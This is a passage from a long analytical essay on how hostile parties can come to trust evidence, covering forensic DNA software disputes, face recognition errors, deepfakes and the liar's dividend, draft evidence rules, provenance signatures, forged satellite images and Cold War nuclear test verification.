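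Gaps this wide are unusual. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, whose code is public, generally agreed to within a factor of ten on DNA mixtures. The California programs did agree on which side the evidence favoured. Perlin and his colleagues say this agreement was enough for the prosecutor, who dropped the more serious charge.

### The fights over source code

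Defendants have asked to read the code of these programs because a validation study can miss a fault that affects few samples. In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett and another man after seeing them fire into a crowd, and TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted to see the code before they cross-examined the program's designer. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey granted them access under a protective order that bars the defence from passing on trade secrets. A defendant must first show a particular need for the code. The trial judge considers how specific the request is, whether experts support it, and how well an order could protect the company.

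The court cited an earlier inspection in which outside reviewers found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser that New Jersey's police used. It also cited the hidden rule in FST, New York's DNA program. A New Jersey appeals court later reversed a conviction partly because the state had not shown that specialists generally accepted FST, according to a case summary by Midpage.

The court's third example, which is disputed, was that analysts had found errors in STRmix after a court forced its makers to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs filed in the case contained false statements about the program. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey found that tests on known samples had exposed every coding error in STRmix so far. A government scientist in California had found three of them by recalculating the program's results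 by hand.

Caneiro, who was charged with four murders, also had experts inspect the code. One spent three days on it. Another said he had only been "surfing around", but judged the code "quite good". Neither found a bug. The judge said it was speculation to claim that bugs must exist anyway, though he accepted that an inspection that finds no bugs does not prove that a program is reliable.

Both judges had a point. People found FST's hidden rule by reading its code. They found STRmix's errors by checking its calculations, which they could do because STRmix writes out each step. Reading the code or checking the calculations would not explain why a neural network mistakes a log for a gun barrel, so the accused side has to rely much more on tests of such a system.

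### What the reviews of validation found

Caneiro's lawyers also objected that STRmix's developers had written many of the studies supporting it. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers had recommended validation by groups with no stake in the result. The judge did not treat that recommendation as binding. He thought peer review limits an interested author's influence, and that staff at the many laboratories using STRmix have no reason to hide its failures. The second argument is slightly overstated, since a laboratory that found a serious fault might have to reopen its old cases.

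At least one neutral expert had already assessed STRmix. In an earlier federal case, *United States v. Lewis*, the court appointed a special master to report to the judge, and he found that STRmix had extremely low error rates, "at least when used in the manner it was used in these studies."

The error rates that the Caneiro judge reviewed depend heavily on the test. The FBI's study found that the program STRmix wrongly supported including 0.1% of people who had not contributed to a mixture. The rate rose to 1.7% if the analyst assumed one contributor too many. Another study, on a different set of samples, found rates of 1.35% overall and 2.76% for mixtures of four people. The FBI also found that STRmix wrongly excluded 6.1% of true contributors, compared with about 2% in the other study. A lawyer could therefore quote whichever measured rate helped their case.

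The judge admitted the evidence after twelve days of hearings and left these rates to cross-examination. A review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, was more cautious. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) consider such software the best tool available for mixtures, but they say it is inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case, because samples vary in too many ways. An assessor needs results from known samples about as complex as the one in dispute. There was not enough public data for an outsider to judge how reliable laboratories are, and the routine tests of analysts mostly used simple mixtures with plenty of DNA.

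Some laboratories invited NIST to inspect their validation data in private. Butler and colleagues at NIST declined, because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Hostile parties have the same problem with any reviewer who cannot show them the data.

They also point out that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, so testers cannot mark an individual answer right or wrong. Testers can check answers in bulk by comparing a mixture with many people who did not contribute to it. In the formula above, the denominator is the average of the numerator over the whole population, so the average ratio for randomly chosen people must be 1. Therefore, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 can get a ratio above 1,000. One of STRmix's developers testified to nine billion comparisons with non-contributors. Such tests are good at exposing mistakes in the calculation.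 But the average would be 1 even if the program's weights reflected the chemistry badly, so the tests are less useful for judging whether 24 or 1.2 million was the better answer in California.

Success in court is even weaker evidence. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026) is the company's own count of its wins. New Jersey's courts, for example, may treat other courts' decisions as evidence that scientists accept a method, so fifty rulings can rest on far fewer than fifty independent examinations of the data.

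### Faces and documents

In face recognition, test conditions often differ from police use, and true matches are rare. In NIST's tests, the leading programs find the right person in more than 99% of searches when the photographs are good. But police often start with a poor frame from a security camera, and they may search a very large collection. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will produce about ten wrong matches, plus at most one right one if the culprit is in the collection.

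In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face-recognition program matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. He had not been in the shop. The average error rate may be wrong for the person accused. NIST found in 2019 that many programs made false matches at least ten times as often for some demographic groups as for others.

Another problem with language models that analyse documents is that they can answer the same question differently each time, because they usually choose each word partly at random. In the *Weber* case, three computers gave three different answers to the same calculation. STRmix also uses random sampling, yet when Caneiro's lawyer entered the same data and settings on a laptop in court, he got identical results. The maker of a language model can often fix its settings in a similar way, but many users cannot.

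Suppose a model reads a set of field reports and concludes in 30% of its runs that they describe a violation. An accuser who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting that conclusion at least once. The accused side should therefore ask to see the results of every run, or ask for perhaps twenty new ones.

A model may give the same answer on every run and be wrong. In Muki and Owolabi's tests on reports of African conflicts, the best general language model was less accurate in Cameroon than in Nigeria, and no number of repeated runs on the Nigerian reports would have shown this difference.

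### A test that both sides would trust

The two armies could test the howitzer detector when they commit to a version of it, before any dispute arises. They would first list the conditions that matter, such as open fields, woodland and snow. Each army would then photograph its own guns and decoys, and plenty of empty ground, under each condition.

Both armies would be tempted to cheat when choosing the test pictures. The detector's owner would prefer pictures of guns parked in the open, and the other army would prefer pictures of decoys too elaborate for anyone to use in the field. They could agree on how many pictures each condition needs and let an outside examiner draw them at random from both collections. The examiner should also report the results separately for each army's pictures, since a large gap would suggest that someone had chosen pictures to sway the result.

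The examiner would keep the answers hidden until the detector had finished. Before the test, each army would publish a cryptographic commitment to its own answers, so that it could not later claim that a gun was a decoy. The detector should get one attempt, unlike the systems in the BRIGHT challenge. Both armies would have to agree on the examiner, who should have no stake in the result. The special master in *Lewis* is a reasonable model, although a court appointed him.

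Such a test would need about 150 empty scenes with no false alarms, or about 240 with one, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%. Testing four conditions to this standard would take at least 600 scenes. The scenes also have to differ, because 150 pictures of one wood on one morning provide little more evidence than a single picture.

Separate test results for each condition are useful because error rates can differ widely between conditions. A detector might raise false alarms in 0.5% of open fields and 8% of snowy woods. If four fifths of the test scenes were open fields and the rest were snowy woods, its overall false alarm rate would be 2%. If it also caught 95% of guns in both settings, its owner could truthfully advertise a likelihood ratio of 47.5, but the ratio for guns reported in a snowy wood would be about 12. An accused command that initially put the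 probability of guns there at 20% should then raise it to 75% instead of 92%.

Butler and colleagues want validation data to be public. The armies could not publish theirs, because anyone could learn from the pictures how to hide a gun from the detector. But the armies only have to convince each other, and each would know the correct answers for the pictures it had supplied, so it could check the examiner's marking of those pictures without trusting anyone.

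The armies would have to repeat the test whenever the developers changed the detector. In *Caneiro*, the judge accepted that tests of one version of STRmix count as evidence for another to the extent that both work the same way. Retraining a neural network can change its answer to any picture, including ones it used to get right, so the old results would be much weaker evidence for the new version.

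## Whether synthetic media lets a party deny genuine evidence

A howitzer detector could pass every test that two armies set and still give a false report if someone fed it a forged picture. *Synthetic media* are images, video, audio or text that people make or alter with generative AI. One danger is that a court or a government will mistake a fake for a genuine record. Another is that a guilty party will call a genuine recording fake, and people will believe the denial because they know how good fakes have become. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this second danger the liar's dividend.

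Judges who doubt every recording to guard against fakes make it easier for a party to deny genuine ones, but dismissing unproven claims of fakery means admitting more fakes. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, points out that claiming a recording is fake can help a party even if the claim fails. The claim can delay a trial, force the other side to pay for experts, and give people outside the courtroom a reason to keep doubting the recording. It takes seconds to make, but rebutting it may require the original file, the device and a laboratory.

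### Fakes taken as real

Fake videos can hurt innocent people. A Social Science Research Council website summarises an experiment on 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while fake text did not. Crudely edited videos did as much damage as AI-generated ones. A journalist's fact-check reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 American and Dutch experiment in which deepfakes lowered viewers' opinion of a politician even when the viewers realised the videos were fake.

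In a war, people may judge a recording mainly by whose side it helps. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines public reactions to a voice recording posted in March 2024, supposedly of Sudan's army chief discussing an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers found that AI had generated it. Most commenters distrusted the recording, largely because it clashed with their politics. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Some people believed the recording and explained it away. Commenters might have treated a genuine recording in much the same way.

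*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant fooled prosecutors with fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

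### Experiments on politicians who cry "fake"

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments run on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Most participants read about one of four real scandals in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing, while 3,467 watched a video of the remarks instead. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others saw a rebuttal, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the rebuttal stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

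Both rebuttals raised support for the politician when the stories were written. In the two studies that also tested video, the appeal to uncertainty raised support after written stories by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.15 to 0.21. In the first study, about 44% of readers who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a rebuttal. Claiming the story was fake also raised support more than apologising did, and at least as much as a simple denial.

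Video was much harder to deny. The appeal to uncertainty had no significant effect on people who had watched the clip. The attack on opponents also had no significant effect in 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers repeated the study in late 2022. The second study was larger, so it may have been better able to detect a small effect. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* raises another possibility, that such claims will work better against video as more people learn about deepfakes.

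*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a large effect for video in a German experiment. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

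This result conflicts with the American one less than it seems to. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the clip without any response, so some of the gap between the lie and the apology may reflect the harm an apology does by confirming the offence. The lie made people more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip, but that suspicion accounted for only 0.20 of the average 1.22-point difference. The sample was small and mostly students. They did not know the politicians and could not vote for them, so they are a poor model of an electorate but a fairly good one of the distant publics that two warring armies try to win over.

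In the American studies, too, support often rose even though belief in the scandal did not consistently fall. A false denial may work partly by giving people an excuse to do what they already wanted. For example, an ally that wants to keep selling ammunition to an army may need only the claim that evidence against the army is a deepfake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues, from research on fake news, that the main harm may be that voters feel free to disbelieve what is genuine. However, *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the American research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the support gained by lying.

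A careful observer would learn as little from the denial as from Iraq's in 2003, and should instead ask how easily someone could have forged the video. Suppose a real violation would produce a convincing video half the time. If forgery is hard enough that such a video appears in only one in 1,000 cases without a violation, the video has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the observer's probability of a violation from 20% to 99%. If cheap tools raise that rate to one in 20, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability rises only to 71%. Easier forgery therefore weakens genuine evidence even when nobody denies it.

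### The court record so far

Few American judges have had to rule on the problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed every federal trial judge, and Furman reports that 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen of them had faced a deepfake issue. Of the rest, 82% said they would want some initial showing before they considered a claim of fabrication, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change. The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett says reported cases have the same limitation, because a successful deepfake goes undetected.

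In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a landlord-tenant dispute in California, Judge Victoria Kolakowski spotted the fakes herself. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for summary judgment and filed videos, photographs and messages in support. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her reasons for suspecting nine exhibits. Two videos supposedly showed a witness speaking, but the face had little expression, the picture looped, and the mouth did not match the words. Another exhibit appeared to be real footage of the same witness, with a different accent, rhythm and gestures. A photograph from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

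The metadata also helped, because it listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera for one of the videos, and that model is too old to run Apple's AI features. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reports that one plaintiff added to the judge's suspicion at a hearing by mentioning that some of the witnesses in the exhibits had died or could not be reached. Kolakowski ended the plaintiffs' case as a sanction but did not refer them for prosecution. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) reports that a judge upheld the sanction that November.

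*Mendones* offers limited reassurance because the fakes were crude, and a better generator would have left few of the clues the judge relied on. She also had an apparently genuine video of the same person to compare them with. She was suspicious of other exhibits too, but wrote that she did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

The Iowa Supreme Court considered the opposite claim, that a video might be a deepfake, in *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence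 suppressed*). The court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about authenticity, and that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to let the jury see the video. The decision was unanimous, according to LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode* page.

*Amyda* makes it very hard in Iowa to keep a video out of evidence merely by claiming it is a deepfake. But the court applied the ordinary low standard for authenticity, which a witness can usually meet by recognising what the video shows. A forger could now copy a room and a tattoo from photographs, so the same standard would give a defendant little protection if the accuser had sent the police a good fake.

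### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The federal committee's draft Rule 901(c) tries to deal with both dangers by dividing the burden of proof. A party that says its opponent's evidence is an AI fabrication goes first. It must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. If it fails, the court makes no inquiry and the ordinary low standard applies. If it succeeds, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. (The summary in Furman's report places this second burden on the opponent, but the rule's text and note both place it on the party offering the evidence.)

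Suppose the accusing army offered a court a villager's video of a howitzer. The accused army could not stop the trial just by pointing out that fakes exist. But if it showed that the howitzer had a part its manufacturer never fitted, or that the same clouds appeared in an older clip, the accusers would need more than testimony from a neighbour who recognised the road. The draft note explains that such a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. Even if the judge admitted the video, the accused could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

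Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee, said the rule would have changed the outcome of two recent cases. In one, a New York appeals court excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated, over a dissenting objection that the majority was making a party disprove fabrication in every case. In the other, a federal court in Virginia admitted a video on a witness's word despite a credible deepfake challenge.

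Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department identified the weak point when she asked how an honest opponent could produce evidence of a deepfake if good ones are undetectable. Capra replied that other signs might be enough, such as which device the item came from or what other files were stored with it. Judge Furman thought that a defendant could meet the first step fairly easily, for instance by swearing that he was not the man in the video. That would help a defendant who had been framed, but it would also help a guilty one, so the liar's dividend would survive, although the liar would have to risk a perjury charge.

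Some members wanted to wait, arguing that judges have long dealt with forgeries and that anyone who offers a deepfake as genuine commits a crime. Furman answered that AI fakes are unusually easy to make and hard to detect, and that a recording can have an outsized effect on a jury. For now the committee thinks the rule is unnecessary, but it wants a finished text in reserve because rule-making is slow. Even if it had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

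The draft does not directly cover a lawyer who tells jurors that they can't believe anything they see, and its note relies on existing powers to deal with that. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge set aside a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had claimed without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

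### Canada and the International Criminal Court

Canadian law makes digital evidence easier to authenticate. Mach reports that the Canada Evidence Act, which Parliament amended in 2000 to cover electronic evidence, presumes that such evidence is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, objects that many deepfakes easily meet this standard, since a working laptop can store a fake as well as a real photograph. Canada has no reported civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Its few deepfake cases have mostly been criminal cases in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fabricated. Ontario's draft rules, described earlier, would add a penalty for hiding the use of AI, but courts could apply it only if they discovered that AI had been used.

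An international criminal court has less freedom to demand proof from the person who objects. Article 67 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, forbids judges to reverse the burden of proof or make the accused rebut anything. Dashti therefore proposes requiring less of the objector at the first stage than the American draft does. The party offering a file would give a basic account of its authenticity and history. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason to suspect that particular file, but would not have to prove anything. The judges would decide how much further checking the reason justified.

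The lower hurdle helps defendants who cannot afford a laboratory or obtain the original file. It also makes delay easier, because a well-funded defence can think of a concrete reason to doubt almost any video that has passed through several phones. Dashti answers that the judges should keep the extra checking in proportion to the doubt and to how much the file matters.

### How detectors work and where they fail

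Neither set of rules would help much if software could reliably tell real recordings from fakes. A typical deepfake detector is a neural network trained on large collections of both. It learns statistical traces that people cannot see, such as regular patterns in the fine grain of a generated image, or small mismatches between a speaker's mouth and voice. Some forensic tools look for the noise that an individual camera's sensor leaves in every picture. Others look for a *watermark*, a hidden signal that some companies' generators add to everything they produce, but a forger can use a generator that does not add one.

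Most detectors do worse on fakes unlike those they have seen. In a contest that Facebook organised in 2020, the best entry on the public test videos classified about 83% of them correctly. On a hidden set that included new kinds of video, the winner classified about 65% correctly, when guessing would have got roughly half right. Generators and detectors have both changed a great deal since then, but developers still have to train detectors on fakes that already exist. Compression and resizing, which footage from war zones has usually gone through, also cause errors because they can erase the traces of forgery or make a genuine clip look suspicious.

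A detector might flag 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos. If it passes a video that an observer thought equally likely to be real or fake, the observer should become about 90% confident that the video is real. If a new generator reduces the share of fakes the detector catches to 40%, the same result justifies only 61% confidence. A forger who has a copy of the detector can make many versions and release one that passes, in which case the result is no evidence that the video is real.

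OpenAI and Meta, which make generators, warned in October 2026 that deepfakes could create problems for American courts, and OpenAI said that courts may have no reliable way to spot them, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Capra had told the committee in May that even the companies developing these tools could not find a reliable way to detect their products. A detector's result can still give a judge a reason to look further, which is roughly the role Dashti would allow it.

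### What a signed provenance record proves

Engineers have also tried to mark genuine files rather than detect fake ones. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that shows which device or program made the file and how it was edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows the standard calculates a fingerprint of each photograph, adds details such as the time, and signs the result with a secret key. If someone later crops the photograph in a compatible program, the program adds its own signed entry. Anyone can then check that the file still matches its fingerprint and that the key belongs to a maker on a trusted list.

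The usual chain of custody starts only when investigators download a file, whereas a signature made inside the camera covers the file from its creation. The signature still does not prove that the scene was what it seemed. A photograph of a plywood howitzer can carry a valid signature, and so can a photograph of an image on a good screen.

The record is also easy to lose. Many social media and messaging services remove this data when someone uploads a file, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's history. Most phones in a war zone may never have signed their recordings at all. Dashti argues that a missing record should not be enough reason to reject a video from a witness or victim.

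As signing spreads, it may become harder to insist that an unsigned recording is genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines the liar's dividend as the probability, from an observer's point of view, that a genuine unsigned recording is fake. The table assumes that 90% of all recordings are genuine and that forgers cannot sign theirs, and it shows how an observer should judge an unsigned recording.

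| Share of genuine recordings that are signed | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine | Liar's dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 95% | 31% | 69% |

A technology that protects people with new cameras makes it easier to dismiss a video from a villager's old phone, even though the video itself hasn't changed.

The calculation also assumes that forgers cannot obtain a valid signature, and a hostile party has no reason to grant that. In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a composite containing an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. A government could also order a manufacturer to hand over its keys. If the accusing army operates the satellite, its officers hold the key, and the signature proves only that the accusers vouch for their picture. The accused army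 would learn more from a signed image if a company in a neutral country had taken it, and more still if several countries' satellites had photographed the same wood.

### Fabricated satellite images

Forged satellite images are older than generative AI. Four days after flight MH17 was destroyed in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the move. Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded, from details such as the vegetation, that the ministry's images were several weeks older than labelled. It also argued that someone had edited them, based on software that looks for uneven compression, but specialists in image forensics criticised that method. The comparison with commercial images held up much better, and anyone could repeat it by buying the same images.

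That November, Russian state television broadcast what it called a satellite picture of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Viewers soon found that the ground and clouds matched an old picture from an online map. The aircraft were also far too large for the landscape. Whoever made the picture had pasted existing ones together, so people could find the originals.

Generated images have no such originals. In 2021, Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues trained a neural network on satellite images of several cities and used it to redraw part of Tacoma with the building patterns of Seattle and of Beijing. Searching old maps would not have turned up the resulting pictures. Forging a single image of six howitzers under the trees of a wood would be easier than what Zhao's team did, because few people know what that wood should look like.

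A false satellite image has to fit facts the forger can't control. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so outsiders can often check whether one was overhead at the stated time and whether the shadows match that time. They can also look for another satellite's picture from the same day. This last check is the strongest, but it fails if governments press satellite companies to withhold their pictures, as the United States did with pictures of the Middle East.

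### Many consistent items when fakes are cheap

The judges in the MH17 case thought it inconceivable that anybody could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly. That was a strong argument in 2014, but a small team could now produce dozens of photographs, videos and calls that agree with one another on the vehicle, the weather and the angle of the sun, and could prepare them before the event. The number of matching files and the speed with which they appear are therefore much weaker evidence than they used to be, although much of what convinced the court was more than just a file.

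| Evidence of the kind used in the MH17 case | What a forger could now do cheaply | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the launcher on the road | Generate matching clips from several angles | Give each one an account with years of ordinary local posts |
| Intercepted calls | Clone the speakers' voices | Change the call records of phone companies abroad |
| Photographs of the smoke trail | Draw a trail from two viewpoints that agree | Supply a real camera and memory card for examination |
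| Satellite images of the burned field | Alter a copy of one image | Alter every other satellite's image, and burn the field |
| Metal from the missile | Fake a photograph of it | Embed it in the wreckage and the bodies |

The right-hand column consists mostly of physical objects and of records that outsiders held before anyone knew they would matter. A state could still attack some of these, for example by stealing old accounts or sending someone to burn a field. But such attacks take people and time and leave witnesses, so generative AI has not made them much easier.

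The limit on repeated reports from one suspect detector also applies to videos that a single forger could have made. If an observer puts the chance of such a forgery at one in ten, no number of videos can raise a 20% belief in the accusation above 71%. A foreign phone record can raise it to 98% if the forger could not have forged or altered the record and it is 20 times more probable if the accusation is true than if it is false.

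Investigators can preserve more of this kind of evidence if they act early. They can publish a fingerprint of each file on the day they find it, so that nobody can say they altered it to fit a satellite image released a week later. They can collect the phone as well as the video. They also need to check each clip separately, because an enemy could slip a few fakes into a genuine collection and then expose them to discredit the rest.

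If the villager's video of the howitzer is fake and the accused army controls the road, the army can let monitors inspect the road and the wood that same day. Heavy guns leave ruts in soft ground, and monitors could look for those even after a crew had towed the guns away. An army that calls the video a deepfake but keeps monitors out gives neutral governments a reason to doubt it, much as the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences from the limited access that independent monitors had in eastern Ukraine. Its refusal is not proof, since armies have other reasons to keep strangers away from their positions.

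## When losing parties have accepted findings against them

Hostile parties may accept a damaging finding more readily if they agreed on the method before they knew whom it would favour. An army that keeps monitors out of a wood, for example, has usually been accused of something already. It might have agreed to inspections months earlier, when neither side knew whose guns the monitors would find. A sceptic would expect such an agreement to collapse at the first unwelcome result.

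### The Geneva experts of 1958

In 1958 the United States refused to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests until scientists from both sides had agreed how to detect violations. Eight countries, four from each bloc, sent experts to Geneva that July. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's internal CIA account, describes several points on which the Soviet delegation gave way to evidence it disliked. For example, the delegation had claimed that microphones could pick up explosions in the air from very far away. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 recordings of real tests and found much shorter ranges, and the Soviets accepted their figures almost unchanged. The Soviets also agreed that their aircraft would make occasional flights over Soviet territory, with foreign observers on board, to collect radioactive dust.

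The experts designed a network of 160 to 170 listening posts on land, 15 to 20 of them in the Soviet Union. The Western side refused to rely on existing seismic stations because governments could easily falsify the records. The network would still be unable to identify 20 to 100 underground disturbances a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more, and the experts agreed that inspectors should visit those sites. The experts did not settle who would work at the posts. According to Hansard (1959), Britain proposed recruiting many of the staff from neutral countries, while the Soviet proposals excluded neutrals.

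The Geneva experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. The United States set off seven more that October. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that American seismologists concluded from the new data that small underground explosions were considerably harder to identify than the experts had thought. In Washington, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) looked for ways to improve the network without adding staffed posts. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data.

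The scientists met again in November 1959 and disagreed about almost everything. The Soviets objected that the American seismograph was not the instrument that both sides had specified in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument met the specification, including the Soviet ones. The Soviets also wanted to exclude two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. To relate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*, the two delegations fitted different lines:

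American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The lines cross at about 45 kilotons and move apart as explosions get smaller. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a gap of half a unit of magnitude greatly changed how many earthquakes the network would have to distinguish from a small bomb.

| | Geneva experts, 1958 | American reading, 1959 | Soviet reading, 1959 |
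|---|---|---|---|
| Average magnitude of one 22-kiloton test | – | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton test | – | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a one-kiloton test | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

Every scientist sided with his own government, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. Barth found no record that either government had told its scientists to disagree. The conference ended without an agreement, and the test ban of 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

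Agreeing on a method in advance was therefore not enough, though the 1958 agreement was mostly a design for a network. It had no rules for revising the estimates when new data arrived, for excluding readings, or for what to do if no instrument met the specification. When these questions came up, each side already knew which answer would help it. Two armies that approved a howitzer detector in summer could have the same argument once it snowed, unless they had already agreed how to retest it.

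### The 150-kiloton limit and the joint seismic stations

A treaty signed in 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated Soviet yields from stations outside the Soviet Union, using a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic signal, so a Soviet explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looked bigger. As early as 1965, the Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

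*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American experts conceded in 1977 that the estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting. But they recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, to avoid underestimating the tests. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 the director of its arms control agency told Congress that the government called violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which treated American uncertainty as evidence against the Soviets.

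Under the treaty, each side was to disclose the yields of some past tests so that the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange depended on ratification, which Washington put off, and the two sides did not exchange the yields until 1988.

Meanwhile, an American campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. The Central Committee of the ruling Communist Party (CPSU) approved the project that July in *On building seismic stations* (1986), which also ordered press and television coverage. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the three stations in Kazakhstan would work. American universities supplied and installed the instruments, Soviet staff would live at the stations, and American staff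 would work from a shared headquarters. Recordings would go there and could also be collected on computers in Moscow.

When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, Moscow ordered the Americans to switch off the equipment during each test. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* points out that these orders gave outsiders their first official notice of Soviet tests. The US government also created obstacles, refusing visas to Soviet scientists who wanted to set up the American stations unless they agreed to watch a demonstration of a rival method it preferred. A new agreement in June 1987 provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the Soviet test site that could record the tests, with all the data going to both sides. That September the Soviets also set off three chemical explosions of known size to help calibrate the existing stations.

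The rival method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The blast crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. In 1988 the two governments tried both methods on one test in each country. The cables measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. This was reasonable, since the cable method could be off by 30%, and the two sides had agreed from the start to tolerate one or two slight accidental breaches a year. But the Soviet tests that Washington had complained about also fell within the normal scatter for explosions at or below the limit.

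In February 1990 the US government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), a Senate submission by the physicist who had proposed the joint stations, called the original charge false. It noted that the treaty's new rules gave equal weight to the cable and seismic methods, so neither government had to give up the one it trusted. Cochran and Paine both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and wanted a complete test ban, so they had an interest in showing that seismology worked. However, a study by Congress's technology office had also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

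In this dispute the accuser had to accept unwelcome evidence. It did so slowly, without admitting a mistake, and when the Cold War was nearly over, so a sceptic could say that politics had changed first. But the American experts made a partial concession in 1977 based on their own data, while the two governments were still rivals.

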